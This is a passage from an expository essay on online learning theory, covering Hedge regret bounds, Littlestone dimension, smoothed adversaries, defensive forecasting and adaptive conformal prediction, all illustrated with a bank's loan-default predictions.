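The bank also has to know $T$ to set the learning rate. *On Theorem 2.3 in "Prediction, Learning, and Games" by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi* (2010) shows that if the rate decreases over the rounds, the bank doesn't need to know $T$, and the bound is $\sqrt{T \ln K}$, or about 215 in the example.

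No method can do much better. Seldin explains this with an example in which a fair coin toss decides each expert's loss in each round. Over 10,000 rounds, any method, including Hedge, has an expected loss of 5,000. The luckiest of 100 experts will typically lose about 125 less, and that difference is the method's regret.

Hedge's regret bound per round is $\sqrt{\ln K/(2T)}$, the same as the bound for choosing the rule with the fewest training errors from $K$ rules when the $T$ examples are i.i.d. So for a finite list of rules, dropping the i.i.d. assumption doesn't make the bound larger. However, the i.i.d. bound concerns a single rule's error on future cases, while regret concerns a changing series of predictions on cases that have already happened.

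Regret can be far smaller when the experts give probabilities, because the forecaster can choose a probability between theirs, which isn't possible with yes-or-no answers. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, prove that with the loss $(p-y)^2$ for each forecast $p$, total regret with $K$ experts is at most $\frac{1}{2}\ln K$. For 100 experts, that is about 2.3, regardless of the number of rounds.

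Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, study another loss, minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. They conclude that, under some regularity conditions, the difficulty depends mainly on the hypothesis class and much less on what might have generated the data. Suppose the bank competes with the best constant forecast, chosen after the fact. Over 10,000 loans, the smallest regret it can guarantee on every sequence is about 4.8. If the loans are i.i.d., the smallest expected regret it can guarantee is about 4.3. The i.i.d. assumption makes almost no difference here, because the gap between these figures is tiny compared with the total loss of the best constant forecast. With 800 defaults, that forecast is 8% and its total loss is about 2,788.

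These bounds require the bank to see how every expert did in every round, but a doctor sees only the result of the treatment the patient received. Seldin describes a version of Hedge for this case, which divides the observed loss by the probability of making that choice and counts the other losses as zero. The estimates are correct on average but much noisier, and Seldin proves a larger bound of $\sqrt{2KT \ln K}$. With $K = 100$ treatments and $T = 10{,}000$ patients, it is about 3,035, or 30 points per 100 patients.

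### An opponent who keeps halving the range

Hedge's bound is infinite for an infinite class, such as all rules of the form "predict default if debt exceeds $t$ times income". With i.i.d. data that class is easy to learn, because its VC dimension is 1. Suppose some cut-off fits every loan perfectly, and the bank sets its own cut-off at the highest debt-to-income ratio among the loans repaid so far. It errs only when a borrower repays with a higher ratio than any earlier borrower who repaid. If all orders of the loans are equally likely, this happens at loan $n$ with probability at most $1/n$. Over 10,000 loans, the bank makes fewer than 10 errors on average.

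An opponent who chooses the loans one at a time can make the bank wrong on all 10,000. For each loan, the opponent picks a ratio in the middle of the range where the perfect cut-off might still lie, then makes the outcome the opposite of the bank's prediction.

| Loan | Debt-to-income ratio | Bank's prediction | Outcome | Cut-offs that still fit every loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | repay | default | 0 to 0.5 |
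| 2 | 0.25 | default | repay | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | default | repay | 0.375 to 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4375 | repay | default | 0.375 to 0.4375 |

After 20 loans the range is less than a millionth wide and the bank has made 20 errors, but the range still contains cut-offs that fit every loan. Randomising its predictions would at most halve the bank's expected number of errors, because the opponent can decide each outcome by tossing a coin and still leave a cut-off that fits them all.

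The VC dimension doesn't reflect this danger because its definition fixes all the cases before anyone labels them, whereas the opponent picks the second loan after seeing the bank's prediction on the first. The *Littlestone dimension*, introduced by Nick Littlestone in the 1980s, allows for this. It is defined using trees with a case at every branching point and two branches below it, one for "default" and the other for "repay". The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the largest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the class. If all the branching points on the same level had to hold the same case, this depth would be the VC dimension. For cut-offs on a line, the tree can have any depth, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

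*An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) credits Littlestone with proving that, when some rule in the class is perfect, this dimension equals the smallest limit on mistakes that any learner can guarantee. His optimal learner works as follows.

1. For the new case, divide the rules that still fit the record into those that predict "default" and those that predict "repay".
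2. Compute the Littlestone dimension of each group, and make the prediction of the group with the larger one.
3. When the outcome appears, discard the rules that got it wrong.

*Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018) explains that this works because every mistake lowers the dimension of the remaining rules by at least one. If both groups had the same dimension as the whole, joining their trees at a new branching point would form a deeper tree than the class allows.

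If a bank rounds its ratios so that only 1,000 cut-offs are possible, the set of cut-offs has a Littlestone dimension of 9, because 1,000 rules can be halved at most nine times. If no cut-off is perfect, Hedge limits regret over 10,000 loans to about 186. For infinite classes, *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (2023) shows that the best possible regret grows as the square root of the product of the Littlestone dimension and $T$, up to logarithmic factors. If the dimension is infinite, no method can make regret per round approach zero on every sequence.

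Cut-offs are the general obstacle. *Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) cites a theorem by the logician Saharon Shelah that connects the Littlestone dimension with cut-offs. Any class with infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily long lists of cases that its rules divide the way cut-offs divide a line. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) remarks that people usually read Littlestone's result as negative, because even simple classes have infinite dimension.

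The optimal learner is also hard to run, since it has to compute a Littlestone dimension twice per round. *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (2026) studies learners that can only check whether some rule in the class fits a given set of labelled examples. It shows that these learners can achieve vanishing regret per round, using a number of checks that depends on the dimensions of the class.

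### Opponents with limited precision

The halving strategy requires an opponent who can place a borrower's ratio with unlimited precision. In *smoothed online learning*, the opponent instead chooses a probability distribution for each new case, with a density at most $1/\sigma$ times that of a fixed base distribution, such as the uniform one. With a uniform base and $\sigma = 0.001$, the opponent must spread the ratio over at least a thousandth of its range. The opponent can still choose the outcomes arbitrarily. *Online Learning* (2011) used cut-offs as its example in examining whether smoothing could make classes with infinite Littlestone dimension learnable.

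The bank can replace the infinitely many cut-offs with 10 million evenly spaced ones, because an opponent with limited precision can't exploit tiny differences between rules. Two neighbouring cut-offs disagree only about ratios that fall in the gap between them. The opponent hits any particular gap with probability at most 1 in 10,000 per round, or at most about once in 10,000 rounds on average. So the bank loses very little by considering only the 10 million cut-offs, and Hedge's regret against those is at most about 284. If the opponent were a thousand times as precise, the bank would need a thousand times as many cut-offs, but the bound would rise only to about 339.

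The argument is harder when the opponent chooses each distribution after seeing the earlier rounds. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) proved that regret is then still nearly the same as for i.i.d. data, which settled an open problem. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) states the bound for a class of VC dimension $d$ as

$$\sqrt{T \times d \times \log(T/\sigma)}.$$

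This bound becomes much weaker with many attributes. If a borrower has ten attributes and the opponent can confine each to a thousandth of its range, $\sigma$ is $10^{-30}$. For rules that compare a weighted sum with a cut-off, the formula gives about 2,900 errors for 10,000 loans, or 29 per 100.

The bank can't estimate $\sigma$ from its records either, since it sees only one loan from each of these distributions. Borrowers who all report exactly the same ratio violate the cap for every $\sigma$, because putting all the probability on one value makes the density unbounded. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) studies more generally which limits on the opponent make a class learnable. If the opponent doesn't react to the learner, a class with finite VC dimension is learnable when rules that rarely disagree under the base distribution also rarely disagree under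 the opponent's. This condition is weaker than a cap on density, but it is still an assumption about where the data come from.

### Forecasts that leave the sceptic nothing to bet on

*Defensive forecasting*, which Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005, lets the forecaster see the sceptic's strategy before each round. Unlike smoothing, it doesn't limit the opponent. In the betting game, the sceptic's capital changes by $S(p)(y-p)$, where her stake $S(p)$ is the number of tickets she buys at price $p$. If she must announce her stake for every possible price in advance, and $S(p)$ changes continuously with $p$, the forecaster can always choose a forecast $p$ that prevents her from gaining.

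1. If $S(1)$ is zero or positive, forecast 100%. She is paying the full price of 1 for tickets that pay at most 1.
2. Otherwise, if $S(0)$ is zero or negative, forecast 0%. She is giving tickets away.
3. Otherwise her stake is positive at 0% and negative at 100%, so it is zero somewhere in between. Forecast that value.

The remaining task is to choose a sceptic who would get rich from any forecasts that aren't *calibrated*. Calibrated forecasts match the observed frequencies, so that it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Perdomo and Recht use a sceptic who bets that past errors will continue. Her stake at a forecast $p$ adds up all past errors $y_s - p_s$, and gives more weight to those made at similar forecasts:

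$$S(p) = \sum_{s} k(p, p_s)\,(y_s - p_s), \qquad k(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\min(p,q)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\min(1-p,1-q)^2 + \tfrac{5}{6}.$$

Suppose the bank has forecast 10% for 100 loans, of which 14 defaulted, and 30% for another 100, of which 26 defaulted. The errors add up to +4 at 10% and −4 at 30%. The sceptic's stake is 0.64 for any forecast up to 10%, falls in a straight line to −0.16 at 30%, and stays there for all higher forecasts. The stake is zero at 26%, so the bank forecasts 26%. The sceptic's capital then stays the same whatever the borrower does.

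This choice keeps the errors from piling up. In the simplest case, the sceptic looks only at the total error so far, $S$. If the next error is $d = y - p$, the square of the new total is

$$(S + d)^2 = S^2 + 2dS + d^2.$$

The forecaster makes the middle term zero or negative, so the square grows by at most 1 per round, and the total error after $T$ rounds is at most $\sqrt{T}$. With the weights $k$, the same argument bounds many weighted totals at once. If each error is multiplied by a function of the forecast that stays between 0 and 1 and has a slope of at most 1, the sum is at most $\sqrt{8T/3}$, or about 163 for 10,000 loans. (Perdomo and Recht give $\sqrt{2T}$, but their argument requires another factor of 4/3 under the root.) For example, the bank can't have forecast 10% for every loan if 14% of the borrowers defaulted, because the errors would sum to 400.

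This *smooth calibration* is weaker than ordinary calibration, which treats each forecast value separately. No deterministic forecaster can guarantee ordinary calibration, because an opponent can make borrowers default whenever the forecast is below 50% and repay otherwise. Perdomo and Recht solve this by rounding forecasts at random. On a grid of 5-point steps, a forecast of 89% becomes 90% with probability 0.8 and 85% with probability 0.2.

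The forecasts correct past errors and need not be informative about the next loan. If the borrower with the 26% forecast repays, the next forecast is about 19%. If that borrower defaults, it is 100%, an implausible estimate of the next borrower's risk. When the sceptic looks only at the total error, the method repeats the last outcome, forecasting 100% after a default and 0% after a repayment. The average forecast then differs from the default rate by at most $1/T$.

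Sensible calibrated forecasts can still be uninformative. If 8% of borrowers default, a bank that forecasts 8% for everyone is calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish good applicants from bad ones. Perdomo and Recht therefore let the sceptic use the borrowers' attributes too, which gives the forecaster low regret against the best weighted sum of those attributes. If the attributes and the weights each have length at most 1, their bound on the total excess squared error over 10,000 loans is about 1,039. With 800 defaults, forecasting 8% for everyone has a total squared error of only 736, so the bound is useless for that many loans. Over a million loans, the bound is about 0.01 per loan, which begins to be informative.

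### Widening an interval after a miss

Conformal prediction gives intervals with a guaranteed rate of misses if the data are exchangeable. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop that condition by adjusting the intervals as outcomes arrive. Suppose the bank predicts how much it will recover from each defaulted loan and wants its intervals to miss 10% of the time. It keeps a working error rate $\alpha_t$, which starts at 10%, and makes each interval just wide enough to have covered a share $1-\alpha_t$ of past errors. After each case it updates

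$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(0.1 - \text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. With their step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.45 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05. One miss therefore balances nine hits.

If the working rate falls below zero, the next interval includes every possible amount, so it can't miss, and the rate rises again. Above 100%, the interval is empty and must miss, which lowers the rate. The working rate therefore never leaves the range from $-\gamma$ to $1+\gamma$. But it is also the starting rate plus $\gamma$ times the sum of all the differences $0.1 - \text{miss}_t$, so those differences can't add up to much. After $T$ cases,

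$$\left|\text{share of misses} - 0.1\right| \le \frac{0.9 + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

For 10,000 cases and $\gamma = 0.005$, this margin is $0.905/50$, or 1.8 percentage points, so the intervals miss the true value between 8.2% and 11.8% of the time on every possible sequence. For 2,000 cases, the margin is 9 percentage points.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility, using a forecasting model that they refitted to the latest 1,250 trading days. They examined 12 stocks and plotted four, which they chose because intervals with a fixed error rate clearly failed on them. During the 2008 financial crisis, the fixed-rate intervals often missed the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The adaptive intervals' hit rate over any two years stayed within the range expected if each day had an independent 10% chance of a miss. The adaptive intervals also did well on the other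 eight stocks.

The experiment is better evidence for the method than the theorem is. According to *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024), the proof uses no property of conformal prediction, and even random sets satisfy the bound if the set is empty at one extreme of the working rate and includes everything at the other. A larger step also tightens the bound while making the intervals worse. With $\gamma = 0.05$, the margin for 10,000 cases falls to 0.19 points. With $\gamma = 1$, one miss would lower a working rate of 10% to −80%, and at least the next eight intervals would include everything.

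A bank can meet the 90% coverage target without looking at any data. If it repeatedly gives nine intervals that include every amount and then one that is empty, it misses exactly once in every ten cases. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a "Trivial Predictor" among its baselines to show that coverage is a weak measure.

A bound on regret can rule this out. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) uses a loss that penalizes intervals for being too wide as well as too narrow. At a 10% target, each dollar of excess half-width adds 0.10 to the loss, and each dollar of shortfall adds 0.90. Suppose the prediction is always off by \$1,000, and the bank alternates between half-widths of \$2,000 and zero in the ratio 9 to 1. Its average loss is 180 per case, while a constant half-width of \$1,000 has zero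 loss.

Low regret doesn't guarantee the right share of misses either, so a method may need to satisfy both criteria. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) designs a loss under which any learner whose regret per round shrinks to zero also reaches the target share of misses in the long run, even with limited feedback about the outcomes.

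### From an average to a single case

The average hit rate over 10,000 intervals doesn't measure the chance that any one of them hits. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, distinguish the gap between the average chance of a hit and the target from the average gap across individual cases. In the cycle of nine all-inclusive intervals and one empty one, the average chance of a hit is exactly the 90% target. But each all-inclusive interval has a 100% chance, which is 10 points too high, and the empty one has a zero chance, which is 90 points too low, so the average gap is 18 points.

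Liang and colleagues aim for a small gap in every round. To get it, they assume that the data are independent, but the distribution may change over time in ways the bank doesn't know. Their method counts misses over many recent stretches of data and restarts when a stretch has more or fewer misses than chance would explain. They use the independence assumption to work out how much the count should vary by chance. If the distribution changes abruptly $N$ times, the gaps over $T$ cases add up to about $\sqrt{(N+1)T}$, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, and no method of this kind can do better in the worst case. With three changes in 10,000 cases, the average gap is about 2 points.

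This assumption fits the example of good and bad years. Once we know whether each year is good or bad, errors on different loans are independent, and a new year changes only the distribution. Loans to members of the same household would still violate the assumption.

Gibbs and Candès's original paper also included a result about individual rounds, but it relied on a model of how the data change. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes that result's main assumptions. But turning the new bound into one on coverage over short periods requires the chance that the prediction set contains the true value to change smoothly with the working error rate. Bounds on the next few cases therefore still require some assumption about probabilities, though a weaker one than i.i.d. data.

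The guarantees for experts have a similar limit. If all 100 experts are wrong on at least 40% of the loans, the bank can keep its regret within 152 and still be wrong on more than 40%. Perdomo and Recht stress that predictions with low regret are "only as good as the baseline they are compared to". They add that nothing can guarantee in advance that the baseline will fit the data. Adding experts helps if one of them is good, and it raises the bound slowly, from 152 with 100 experts to about 263 with a million. But the bank has to think of the good expert itself.

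All the bounds above assume that the bank learns each outcome before it makes the next prediction, but loans can take years to default. If each outcome arrives 100 loans late, the bank can run 100 copies of Hedge in turn, so that each copy receives the outcome of its last prediction before it predicts again. Each copy then makes only 100 of the 10,000 predictions, and the total bound rises from 152 to about 1,520, or 15 errors per 100 loans. If the delay were several years, the bank would make most of its predictions before the first outcome arrived.

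The guarantees end once the bank stops updating. A defensive forecaster achieves a perfect record by reacting to its errors, which a frozen copy can't do. Seldin gives this as the reason ordinary machine learning must assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

A standard way to turn an online method into a fixed rule is to run it through the 10,000 loans, save the rule it uses in each round, and then choose one of the saved rules at random. Perdomo and Recht show that if the loans are i.i.d., the chosen rule's expected error on a new loan exceeds that of the best expert by at most the regret per round, which is 1.5 percentage points for 100 experts.

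The proof uses the i.i.d. assumption in one step. The rule in round $t$ depends only on the loans before it, so loan $t$ is a fair test of that rule. If loan $t$ and next year's loans follow the same distribution, whatever the earlier loans were, the rule's expected loss on loan $t$ equals its error rate next year. Averaging over the rounds then shows that low regret on past loans implies low error on future loans. If the 10,000 loans all came from one good year, the regret bound would still be correct for them, but the fixed rule could be wrong about twice as many loans in a bad year.
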